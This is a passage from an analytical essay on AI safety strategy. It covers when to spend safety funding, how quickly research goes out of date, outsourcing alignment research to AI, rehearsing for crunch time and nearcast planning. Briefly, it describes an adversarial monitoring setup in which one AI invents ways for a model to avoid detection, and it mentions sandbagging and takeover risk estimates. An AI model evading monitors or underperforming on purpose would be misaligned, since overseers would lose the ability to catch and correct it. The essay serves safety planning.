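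In Cook and Corlouer's model, preparedness combines research and influence, and neither can fully replace the other. As preparedness increases, the chance that AGI goes well rises along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. They multiply this chance by the probability that AGI arrives in each year, reduce the result by 2 per cent for every year of delay to allow for other catastrophes, and add up the results for all years. A program then searches for the spending plan with the highest total.

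The average share of capital to spend each year between 2022 and 2030 depends on the median arrival date and on how hard it is to make AGI safe:

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | about 5% |

Funders were spending an estimated 3 per cent at most. If safety is hard and AGI is far off, saving makes sense because a little more preparedness hardly changes the outcome. If safety is hard and AGI is close, there is no time to save.

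Compared with spending 2 per cent a year on each of research and influence, the best plan improves the expected outcome by 2 to 39 per cent. For medium difficulty and a 2040 median, the paper's table gives 15 per cent, but its discussion gives about 30 for what looks like the same case. The headline range for spending was 5 to 35 per cent a year. To find a plan that does well under many assumptions, Cook later drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges. The best fixed rate was then 4 to 6 per cent a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was about 8 per cent until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. He warned that the check used few samples.

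The effect of the yearly loss is hard to see in these results because the published comparisons vary the discount rate, the growth of money, the starting budget, diminishing returns and other inputs, but not the loss of research. Using a rate of 12.5 per cent instead of 3 should move some research spending later. Finding out how much would require rerunning the model, for which Cook and Corlouer published the code.

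The model can also include a warning period, during which the funder knows that AGI is close and spends some of the remaining money. Spending a tenth of it over six months raises the expected outcome by 36 per cent, and spending a fifth over a year raises it by 56 per cent. Including a warning period also makes the best plan spend faster beforehand, which the researchers had not expected. They took these gains as a reason to learn to recognise when AGI is close and to have a plan ready.

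The gains are large even though Cook and Corlouer assumed that money buys very little research in those months. Under that assumption, doubling spending produces only 1.035 times as much research, because they thought only a few people inside the leading laboratory would be able to do useful work. Experiments with automated researchers in 2026 suggest that this is too pessimistic for problems with good benchmarks. Cook and Corlouer anticipated the possibility and advised anyone who expects capable AI tools before AGI to assume higher returns for the warning period, which would make money saved for crunch time more valuable.

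The model's biggest acknowledged weakness is that it leaves out research done without the funder's money. This matters most if AGI is far off, since other people then have longer to solve the problem. Other acknowledged weaknesses are the assumptions that the funder cannot delay AGI, that progress in AI neither helps safety research nor results from it, and that the returns to spending stay the same for decades. The model also has about 40 inputs, and its search does not always find the best plan.

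The inputs can quickly become wrong, as the starting budget did. Cook and Corlouer put the movement's wealth at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, and estimated that at least $4 billion would go to AI safety. They published on 24 October 2022, and Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt the next month. In their table, halving the starting money lowers the expected outcome from 0.32 to 0.22.

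The best spending schedule also depends on the arrival date. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) compared two forecasts of that date, with medians of 2027 and 2039. Someone nearly certain of the wrong forecast could improve the expected outcome by 20 to 40 per cent by adopting the right one and spending accordingly. Changing one's confidence in a forecast by less than 10 percentage points made almost no difference, and even moving from 40 to 60 per cent made very little. A funder with a rough view of the date therefore gains little from refining it.

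Their alternate model may be more useful than the main one for this report's question. It has two stocks. The first holds things that grow, such as skills, people and trust, at 40 per cent a year at first and later at 20. The second holds direct work, which the funder produces by drawing on the first stock, and it loses 50 per cent of its value a year. With a median arrival date of 2040 or 2050, the best plan uses up to around 3 per cent of the growing stock a year in the early years. With a median of 2030, it uses 5 to 10 per cent. The plan draws most heavily on the stock after the single most likely year of arrival. This fits Ord's advice, but it follows largely from the inputs, because the model assumes that the first stock grows by 20 per cent or more a year while direct work loses half its value.

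### Two simpler models

The charity writer Michael Dickens had earlier asked in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* whether a funder should spend faster if AI is close. In his model, the funder decides how much to spend once a decade. AGI arrives on an unknown date and is safe only if the funder has paid for enough research by then, but nobody knows how much is enough. Everyone dies if there is too little research; otherwise, the funder benefits from whatever money is left.

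If the median arrival date is around 2050, spending under the best plan peaks at 3 per cent of capital a year. If the median is ten years away, the best plan is to spend 5 per cent a year in the first decade and 1 to 2 per cent a year afterwards. If it is a hundred years away, the best plan is to spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1 per cent a year.

These spending rates are far below Cook and Corlouer's, mainly because Dickens values money left over after AGI. In an earlier draft he gave it no value, and the best plan spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything. Dickens also assumes that research never goes out of date. Adding a yearly loss would make early research worth less and lower his early rates further, so the yearly loss doesn't explain Cook and Corlouer's higher rates.

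A commenter asked what would change if labour were scarce instead of money. People can't save labour as they save money, but they can use it to recruit and train others. Dickens assumed that the field had 1 per cent of the labour it needed and that capacity-building returned 20 per cent a year. With a median timeline of 2050, the best plan in his model was to do nothing but build capacity until 2050, then spend about 30 per cent of each decade's labour on research. He wasn't sure he had modelled it correctly. The plan is also extreme, since half of the probability falls before 2050, when the field would have done no research. It probably comes out best because, with 1 per cent of the labour required, research in the early decades would almost never be enough.

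The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt concentrated on that early half. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared work for a world in which human-level AI comes within 20 years with work for one in which it comes 20 to 70 years from now. He assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. In that case the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work, and an extra hour is worth 1/r, where r is the total that the problem will ever receive. The value of an hour on the "soon" problem relative to an hour on the "later" one is then

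(p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon),

where p is the probability of facing the problem and n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be.

Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work, which multiply to 3.3. An hour of direct work on the earlier scenario was therefore worth about three times as much, even though that scenario was less likely, because so few other hours would go into it. If work instead attracts more work, and the total grows exponentially, the date drops out of the calculation and past work replaces total work. The median ratio of past work was 3, giving 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work for the later date was worth about 50% more. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between these two estimates. He concluded that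 neither kind of work is a hundred or more times as valuable as the other, and that work for a distant date should mainly aim to attract people.

If "soon" averages 10 years away and "later" 45, the guessed relevance ratio of 1.5 implies a loss of about 1 per cent a year, lower than any rate that people have stated outright. The five guesses ranged from 0.5 to 3, so one person thought that work for the later date would turn out to be more relevant. The people guessing may have had different work in mind for each date, in which case the low figure reflects how well people can choose work that lasts. Cotton-Barratt chose such work for his own project. The project summary in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, states that superintelligent systems were not expected to share the architectures of the day, and that this might favour building long-term capabilities in safety research.

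His "soon" period ends in 2035. With the median of 2038 in *Broad Timelines* and a constant yearly chance, the probability of arrival by 2035 is about 40 per cent, and the ratio of probabilities is 0.7 instead of 0.22. If the other medians had stayed the same, the early scenario would now come out ahead in both versions, by factors of about 11 and 2. But far more people work on near-term AI safety now than in 2015, so each extra hour on it is less valuable than his figures imply.

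### Which arrival date to plan for

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), by the research organisation Forethought, returned to the same choice with three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It set aside how likely each date is and compared how much effect work would have under each. For work against AI takeover, the effect is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future if there is no takeover. Forethought argues that this value also depends on the date. It is responding to people who favour focusing on early dates because the risk is higher and fewer people will have worked on it.

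Two of its researchers, Mia and Will, estimated that value by multiplying four probabilities: that power does not end up with fewer than 20 people, that there is no other catastrophe, that enough of those in charge have good values, and that humanity does not then go wrong in working out and combining what it values. On a scale where 1 is a near-best future, Mia got 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and Will got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, but this doesn't change the order of her results. The estimates for 2027 are lower than for 2035 mostly because a sudden takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power, and those for 2045 are lower mostly because China is more likely to be in the lead. Mia and Will stress that the estimates are rough, and that they might have ranked 2027 first on another day.

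So someone who can reduce the risk equally well at either date should prefer 2035 to 2027, by 29 per cent on Mia's figures and 54 per cent on Will's. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start at once can probably reduce the risk by enough extra in 2027 to outweigh that difference. Funders probably can't, since tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two, so Forethought favours dates nearer 2035 for them. For work on making the future better if there is no takeover, Forethought tentatively favours 2045, when survival is more likely.

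Forethought gives no figure for how fast prepared techniques go out of date. A technique finished now has eight more years to lose usefulness if the date is 2035 than if it is 2027. A loss of 3 per cent a year would cancel Mia's 29 per cent, and about 5 per cent would cancel Will's 54. At 12.5 per cent, the technique is worth roughly half as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one, even after counting the better future. This loss of value strengthens Forethought's advice to people who do direct work, but it hardly affects money, which does not go out of date.

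In Forethought's examples, detailed plans built on ready-to-use techniques are most valuable if AI comes soon. Outreach to school and university students, support for politicians in junior offices, and building an AI safety community in China are more valuable if it comes late, because they take years to produce results. Forethought points out that delaying such work sometimes has drawbacks. It also notes that research aimed at an early arrival builds a community that can move to other problems if AI comes late.

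### Today's forecasts

The formula h/(h + d) can turn a forecast into an expected share. If the yearly chance is constant, h is 0.693 divided by the median wait in years. For the commenter on *Broad Timelines* who put the median for fully automated AI research five years away, h is 0.14. In the essay itself, from March 2026, Ord gives twelve years for transformative AI. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, he considers it likely a decade away. For comparison, the table adds the median of 2040 he used in 2014.

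| Forecast | Median wait | Loss of 3% a year | 12.5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter, 2026 (automated AI research) | 5 years | 82% | 53% | 36% |
| Ord, July 2026 | 10 years | 70% | 36% | 22% |
| Ord, March 2026 | 12 years | 66% | 32% | 19% |
| Ord, 2014 | 26 years | 47% | 18% | 10% |

A constant yearly chance fits Ord's forecast poorly. His 80 per cent interval runs from three years to a hundred, while the formula gives about two to forty. A curve through all three of his figures puts more weight on very late dates, which lowers the expected share at a loss of 12.5 per cent from 32 per cent to a little over a quarter.

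At the same yearly rate of loss, a technique finished today keeps nearly twice as large a share of its value until AI arrives as Ord's forecast implied for one finished in 2014. Shortening the median wait from twelve years to five raises the share from 32 to 53 per cent, while cutting the yearly loss from 12.5 to 3 per cent raises it from 32 to 66 per cent. Choosing work that loses value slowly can therefore preserve more of its value than AI arriving seven years sooner would.

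## Kinds of preparation meant to last

Some researchers try to slow the yearly loss by looking for ideas general enough to survive a paradigm shift. Others expect their work to go out of date and try to make it easy to replace, or do it mainly for the practice.

### Principles instead of techniques

In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that every symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity, one whose total never changes. Momentum is conserved because the laws are the same everywhere, and energy is conserved because they are the same at all times. Her proof covered only classical physics, and it did not carry over when physicists moved to quantum mechanics over the next few decades. The link between symmetries and conserved quantities still held, arguably in a simpler form.

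Wentworth took this as his model in *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm*. Researchers who can't predict the next paradigm can still look for ideas like Noether's link, and accept that the particular proof may not last. His subject is abstraction, or how a summary can leave out most of the details of a thing and still give the right answers about it. He studies it with probability and information theory, although he knows that they don't cover mathematical abstractions such as addition. According to his Telephone Theorem, information that travels far enough either disappears completely or survives almost perfectly. He expects a version of this to hold even if later researchers define "information" and "distance" differently.

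He thought there were too many possible frameworks to guess the next one directly, and that known principles help rule most of them out. Physicists used the equations of electromagnetism to find special relativity, and he believes nobody would have found it without them.

Wentworth also drew on about five years in start-ups. The companies usually had around two years to show results, and they rewrote or dropped most of their code within a year. It therefore made sense to spend the first year on things that would still help once the code was gone, such as knowledge of the users or occasionally a well-designed software library. He thought AI research was in a similar position because he expected the next paradigm in less than five years. Reasoning models arrived in under three years, but they kept the transformer, so interpretability researchers did not have to start again.

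His advice on recognising a lasting principle is the weakest part of the essay. He suggests that people ask themselves whether a principle will last and then trust their instincts, and he names simplicity and generality as the main signs. Generality is not a reliable sign, because the mathematics of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was also general and laboratories don't train models with it.

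His minimum test, whether an idea works on both image and text models, is more useful because researchers can run it today. To use invented numbers, suppose half of all promising ideas are durable, with a 90 per cent chance of surviving any one shift, and the other half are fragile, with a 10 per cent chance. An idea picked at random then has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next shift. If it has already survived a move from one kind of network to another, it has a 90 per cent chance of being durable and an 82 per cent chance of surviving the next shift. The test is less informative if the next shift is unlike any earlier one, but it is cheap because old and unfashionable networks are free to download.

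One reader objected that understanding alone doesn't prevent a catastrophe, so alignment research also needs a plan for reaching a safe outcome. Wentworth answered that someone planning a trip to Australia has to think about flights and hotels, but can work out how to get to the car-rental desk after landing. This answer works only if the remaining steps are easy. Getting a company to adopt a safeguard and keep using it has not been easy, judging by what happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team and Anthropic's commitment to pause.

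### Judging research that AI systems write

Lasting principles matter less if AI systems take over alignment research before the next big shift, because those systems could then redo whatever work the shift invalidates. Wentworth and another alignment researcher have argued about the timing. Wentworth considers it extremely obvious that some shift will invalidate much of today's safety work before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The other researcher also expects a shift by then, if only because AI systems will be doing so much research, but sees no strong reason for it to come before those systems can replace people at all intellectual work.

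The critic also doubted that every field depends on solving one hard central problem. He or she argued that most productive work goes into small problems, and that many people in deep learning failed to notice the field had already solved its central one, so it can be reasonable to work within a paradigm that doesn't obviously suffice. The critic guessed that careful, laborious use of today's strategies could reduce the risk of handing over to superintelligence to perhaps 25 per cent, and possibly much lower. Wentworth found this hard to imagine because he couldn't think of a current technique that would plausibly work on systems far beyond human ability, which may not be neural networks. He accepted that a developer could deliberately keep to today's methods and reject every better one, but thought this very unlikely.

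They also disagree about what people need to understand when handing over the work. Wentworth worries about "slop", research that looks fine in a quick review but isn't. If an AI system writes alignment research that convinces its readers but fails at the next shift, the mistake could be fatal, so readers need to know what makes a result last. His critic thinks that people needn't check every result and could instead examine the system's judgement on other matters, then trust it as they might trust another group of people. Wentworth replied that anyone who can tell slop from good work, and can make sure that each system's more powerful successors stay aligned, has already solved the core of the problem.

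Wentworth had set out his side in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). It starts with a comic sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The expert can't make the client see why this is impossible. Wentworth argues that people who ask an AI system to solve alignment would be in the client's position, and that if they can't recognise a bad answer, they can't improve it by trial and error. He therefore advises people who hope to delegate alignment to become more expert in it themselves, especially in aligning systems much smarter than people, and he thinks even partial expertise helps.

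A reviewer of that essay replied that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so people can get some value from an expert they couldn't replace. If the first claim were mostly false, somebody who solved alignment would be unable to convince anyone else. The reviewer added that this helps only a laboratory that moves one step at a time and thinks for a long time about what its AI system proposes. According to *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. People could first automate work that experiments or formal proofs can check, then use the results to help automate the conceptual part.

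Companies have their own reasons to get better at judging AI-written research, because trouble judging it also slows research on making AI more capable. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* presents this as somewhat reassuring, but cautions that mistakes in other fields may do less harm than mistakes in alignment research, and that a general solution may arrive after most of the time for alignment research has passed.

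Chen and colleagues' experiments with automated researchers don't settle the dispute, because benchmarks showed which ideas worked and nobody had to judge them by reading. A system that isn't trying is fairly easy to catch, since its lack of effort shows up in simple tasks. An honest mistake on a hard conceptual problem is harder to notice, and for such problems Wentworth's advice seems right whichever of the two is right about the timing.

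### Unfinished research as a starting point

People may also be able to leave unfinished research for automated researchers to continue. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that people could prompt AI systems to work on even a "hopelessly incomplete" research programme. Without one, people would have to rely more on the systems' own judgement of what to study. The better people understand the work, the better they can direct it, so partial progress in the last years or months before crunch time has value. Nesov had in mind mathematical subjects such as decision theory, which people might need decades to make practical. He thought interpretability, and methods for keeping an untrusted AI system from doing harm, were more likely to have uses soon.

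If he is right, research that is too slow for people to finish is still worth starting. A commenter pointed to ageing research, where the data come from following people for many years. AI systems could analyse the data quickly, but someone must already have started collecting them.

The commenter Charbel-Raphaël thought that such research is still worth about ten times less if AI arrives soon. Time spent on deep theory can't go to experiments with present systems or to policy. He also worried that a flawed theory could entrench bad ideas in the systems that inherit it, and suspected that researchers already invested in theory would find Nesov's conclusion a little too convenient.

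Nikola Jurkovic argued that somebody also has to want the agents to continue the research. If a laboratory's leaders don't respect a line of work, their agents probably won't pursue it, and the preparation will be wasted. He concluded that researchers should put more effort into being credible to those leaders, including having the credentials to be hired as supervisors of AI agents. He also advised putting off engineering-heavy projects until engineering is cheap.

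Wentworth disagreed about who would decide. He said no laboratory has a large lead, so as long as one of them sells access to a nearly leading model, outside researchers can choose what it works on. Others doubted this would last. Laboratories might keep most of their computing power for their own research, or stop selling models that had become too useful for cyberattacks. If progress sped up, a rival three months behind might also lag much further in ability than it would today.

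Chen and colleagues' results only partly support Nesov, because their agents apparently benefited from a survey of earlier research but not from starting with a human researcher's idea. Nesov was also writing about research without benchmarks. Another commenter thought the most useful things to hand over were a way to check whether an approach works and some evidence on whether it can work at all.

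A clear statement of an unsolved problem may be nearly as useful, since the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* stayed relevant longer than its proposed solutions. A researcher who has one year left to work on a theory that needs ten could reasonably spend that year stating the problem precisely and recording which solutions fail.

### Rehearsing for crunch time

In 2021 one researcher asked what people should do if most alignment research will take place in the last few years before transformative AI, and suggested ways to equip whoever would be working then. People could learn the relevant fields early and find out how much rest gives the best research. Other suggestions were more like training exercises. People could spend a week or a month each year working with no regard for cost, perhaps with an assistant always in the room to talk problems through, to learn which kinds of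 expensive help are worth having. They could also practise picking up new AI tools, since useful ones might appear every month in those final years.

The discussion that followed included a proposal for fire drills, in which an organisation would spend a day or a week pretending that a company had just announced a system that could pass for human, that journalists were calling, and that the safety community was holding an emergency meeting that evening. Someone also pointed out that people could waste much of crunch time arguing about whether it had begun, so they should agree beforehand on who decides that it has.

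None of this depends on a particular way of building AI, so a paradigm shift would do it little harm. It is unclear, however, whether it works, since the organisation that proposed the fire drills had discussed them but never held one.

A later argument, from 2025, is that many of today's safety experiments are rehearsals too. They use poor stand-ins for the dangerous systems people worry about, so their exact numbers mean little. On this view, about 90 per cent of the real work will happen between the day a laboratory trains its first truly dangerous model and the day it starts using that model internally. Delay might then cost the company a billion dollars a day, and the laboratory might have far fewer safety researchers than the whole field has now. Months of work today would therefore be worthwhile if they saved days, or even hours, in that period.

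Early preparation would save time later by providing rough lessons about which technique to try first, reusable software, and knowledge of who is good at what. A research team that already knows one member is good at attacking safety measures doesn't have to find that out under pressure.

The most serious reply was that uninformative experiments can do harm. A perfect reasoner would learn little or nothing from a weak experiment, but people read too much into results and might enter crunch time confident in wrong conclusions. The researcher who had made the argument agreed that this was a real problem. They thought experienced people mostly know not to trust the numbers, but newcomers mistake the warnings for modesty. The critic doubted that even experienced people avoid over-reading results.

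A rehearsal stays useful much longer if it leaves people with a quick way to tell that their old results no longer apply. Suppose a safety team saves 15 days by using a tool from an early experiment if it suits the new model, and loses 3 days if they try it and see that it doesn't. The tool is worth trying if its chance of suiting the model is above one in six. If that chance starts at 100 per cent and falls by 12.5 per cent of its current value each year, the tool stays worth trying for more than 13 years. But if the team wouldn't notice the misfit and would lose 30 days acting on wrong results, the chance has to be above two in three, and the tool is worth trying for only a little over three years.

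Rehearsal is also less useful if crunch time is hard to recognise. One reader expected developers to keep swapping parts in and out of a system made of several models and tools, so that nobody would notice the system as a whole had become dangerous until well afterwards. In that case, constant checking would help more than practice at starting quickly.

### Automating safety work early

Another way to prepare is to hand parts of today's safety work to AI systems now, so that people have a working arrangement when much better systems arrive. One researcher who favoured this distinguished automating a procedure, whose steps people have already worked out, from automating the research itself, including the choice of what to try. He thought many procedures could be automated immediately, but he was much more sceptical about automating research.

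Monitoring is one of his examples. One AI system would invent situations in which a model might misbehave and ways for it to avoid detection, while a second system learned to catch it. A program could determine which system had won, for instance by checking whether a file contained certain text. Because both systems improve with practice, a laboratory could spend more than a million dollars on computing power and expect steady improvement. Using AI to write tests is further along, since Anthropic's researchers showed in 2022 that language models could produce large sets of them.

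He thinks AI systems will make almost all of the preparation redundant once they match the best human safety researchers. He wants a head start of a few months or years, so that people can use each generation of AI to make the next one safer without delay. In his ideal arrangement, the model would be a replaceable part, as it is in a coding assistant that improves the day a new model comes out.

A second argument for starting early rests on an optimistic guess about crunch time. If AI made safety research three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast for another, those two years would yield 11 extra years of research. Delays in fitting AI into projects, and the difficulty of speeding up safety work in particular, might waste half of that, leaving about six. If early practice cut the waste from a half to a quarter, it would add nearly three years.

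Tests go out of date much faster than the software around them. Models can outgrow a set of tests within months, while the code for the tuned lens, an interpretability tool, needed only light editing to run on a new architecture. A laboratory will probably have to replace its tests for nearly every new model, but rewrite the surrounding software only when the architecture changes. Coding agents can do a growing share of that rewriting. People will need longer to decide what a test should measure and to make it hard to cheat, because developers may use its scores to choose among thousands of automated proposals.

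The argument for automating early conflicts with Jurkovic's advice to wait until engineering takes less work. A researcher following that advice might put off a big project that would take seven months now, finish ten small ones in six months, and then do the big one in two with better AI. Building early makes more sense for things that help people use AI systems, such as a well-designed test, than for things the systems will soon build themselves. The researcher who favours automating early also suggests that, in fields where he expects automation to have a very strong effect, people spend part of their time writing detailed proposals for AI systems to carry out later, instead of running the projects themselves. He thinks this suits research that divides into many parallel projects better than research whose steps must come in order.

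### Planning for the systems of the next year or so

Planners can avoid guessing far ahead by assuming that transformative AI is about to arrive, working out what they would do, and redoing the plan when the world changes. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, calls this nearcasting.

Karnofsky's plan is for an imaginary company called Magma, which thinks it can build transformative AI within a year by training models on human feedback across many kinds of task. Magma has more than six months but less than two years to prepare before a less careful rival could deploy something similar. An AI system may turn against people whether Magma goes ahead with its own or holds back and someone else deploys one. Karnofsky lists the properties Magma should aim for, including honesty and a willingness to let people correct the system or shut it down,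 and describes ways to get them, such as breaking a hard task into pieces that a person can judge and having AI systems check one another's reasoning.

The plan depends on human feedback remaining the main way to train powerful systems, and on Magma having months to spare. Human feedback has since become a smaller part of training, so the sections on giving accurate feedback now cover less of the problem. Much of the rest would need little change, because looking for signs of deception and using AI systems as checks don't depend on any one training method. It now looks less likely that Magma would have months to spare, given that Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped its commitment to pause.

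Karnofsky expects any nearcast to look pretty silly in some ways afterwards, but he thinks that repeating the exercise and seeing how the answers change could teach people something. He also thinks advance planning matters most if transformative AI arrives early, because people would have the least time to react. Forethought's estimates are evidence against treating this as a general rule. The commenter on *Broad Timelines* who favours planning for an early date does so for a simpler reason, because less will have changed by then and the work is easier to target.

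Thinking concretely doesn't make the conclusions precise. Two people who extended the Magma exercise estimated Magma's chance of avoiding a catastrophe caused by AI, one at 25 per cent and the other at 56 per cent. Their estimates of how much it would help to double the effort to reduce the risk also differed by a factor of about seven.

In *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, Buck Shlegeris (2023) chose research by describing what a laboratory would probably do if it had to align a powerful system immediately, then asking which research would improve that plan. He took responsibility only for the one or two years in which AI goes from not very important to transforming the economy, because earlier problems seemed less important to him and later ones would be beyond his control.

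He sorted research by the reason for expecting it to help. Some techniques are ready for a laboratory to adopt now. Others should work however the facts turn out, because they assume little more than that the system uses machine learning. These seem most likely to survive a paradigm shift. He also wanted researchers to produce small, safe examples of the failures people fear. He expected these to make easy methods with little theoretical basis much more valuable, since researchers could see which ones worked.

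Shlegeris guessed that thinking about the plan had made his own research perhaps only twice as good as it would have been if he had just done good science on neural networks. He thought he might decide within a year that he had been wasting his time. When he published the talk, he regretted sounding so relaxed about a plan that he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of ending in an AI takeover. Planning for what a laboratory would do today can make current standards seem acceptable.

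A rough calculation compares a plan written once, ten years before AI arrives, with one revised every year. If a plan loses 12.5 per cent of its usefulness each year, the early plan keeps a little over a quarter. The latest version of the revised plan is on average six months old when AI arrives and keeps about 94 per cent. If each revision takes a quarter of the original effort, the revised plan takes a little over three times as much work as the early one. The usefulness per hour of work is about the same, but three poor plans can't replace the one good plan a laboratory needs in crunch time. At a yearly loss of 50 per cent, the early plan keeps less than 1 per cent of its usefulness and the revised plan keeps more than 70 per cent.

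The same reasoning suggests how often to revise. Let V be the value of having a fully up-to-date plan ready for a year, c the cost of redoing it, and d the yearly loss. If people redo it every T years, they lose roughly VdT/2 a year because the plan is out of date, and spend c/T a year on revision. The total is smallest when

T = √(2c / (Vd)).

If redoing the plan takes effort worth 5 per cent of V, the best interval between revisions is about 11 months at a yearly loss of 12.5 per cent, and about 5 months at 50 per cent. Davies and Bearman revised their monitoring framework after four months, and Anthropic published five versions of its scaling policy in less than five months of 2026. These revisions suggest that a loss rate closer to 50 per cent than to 12.5 is realistic for documents that depend on the details of current models.

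The formula leaves out one drawback of regular revision. If everyone plans only for the next year or so, nobody starts work that takes longer. The six-step programme for a deception test needs four years, so it would look too slow in every yearly plan, and four years later there would still be no test. A planner can avoid this by setting aside part of the budget for long projects and using the yearly revision only to decide whether to continue them.
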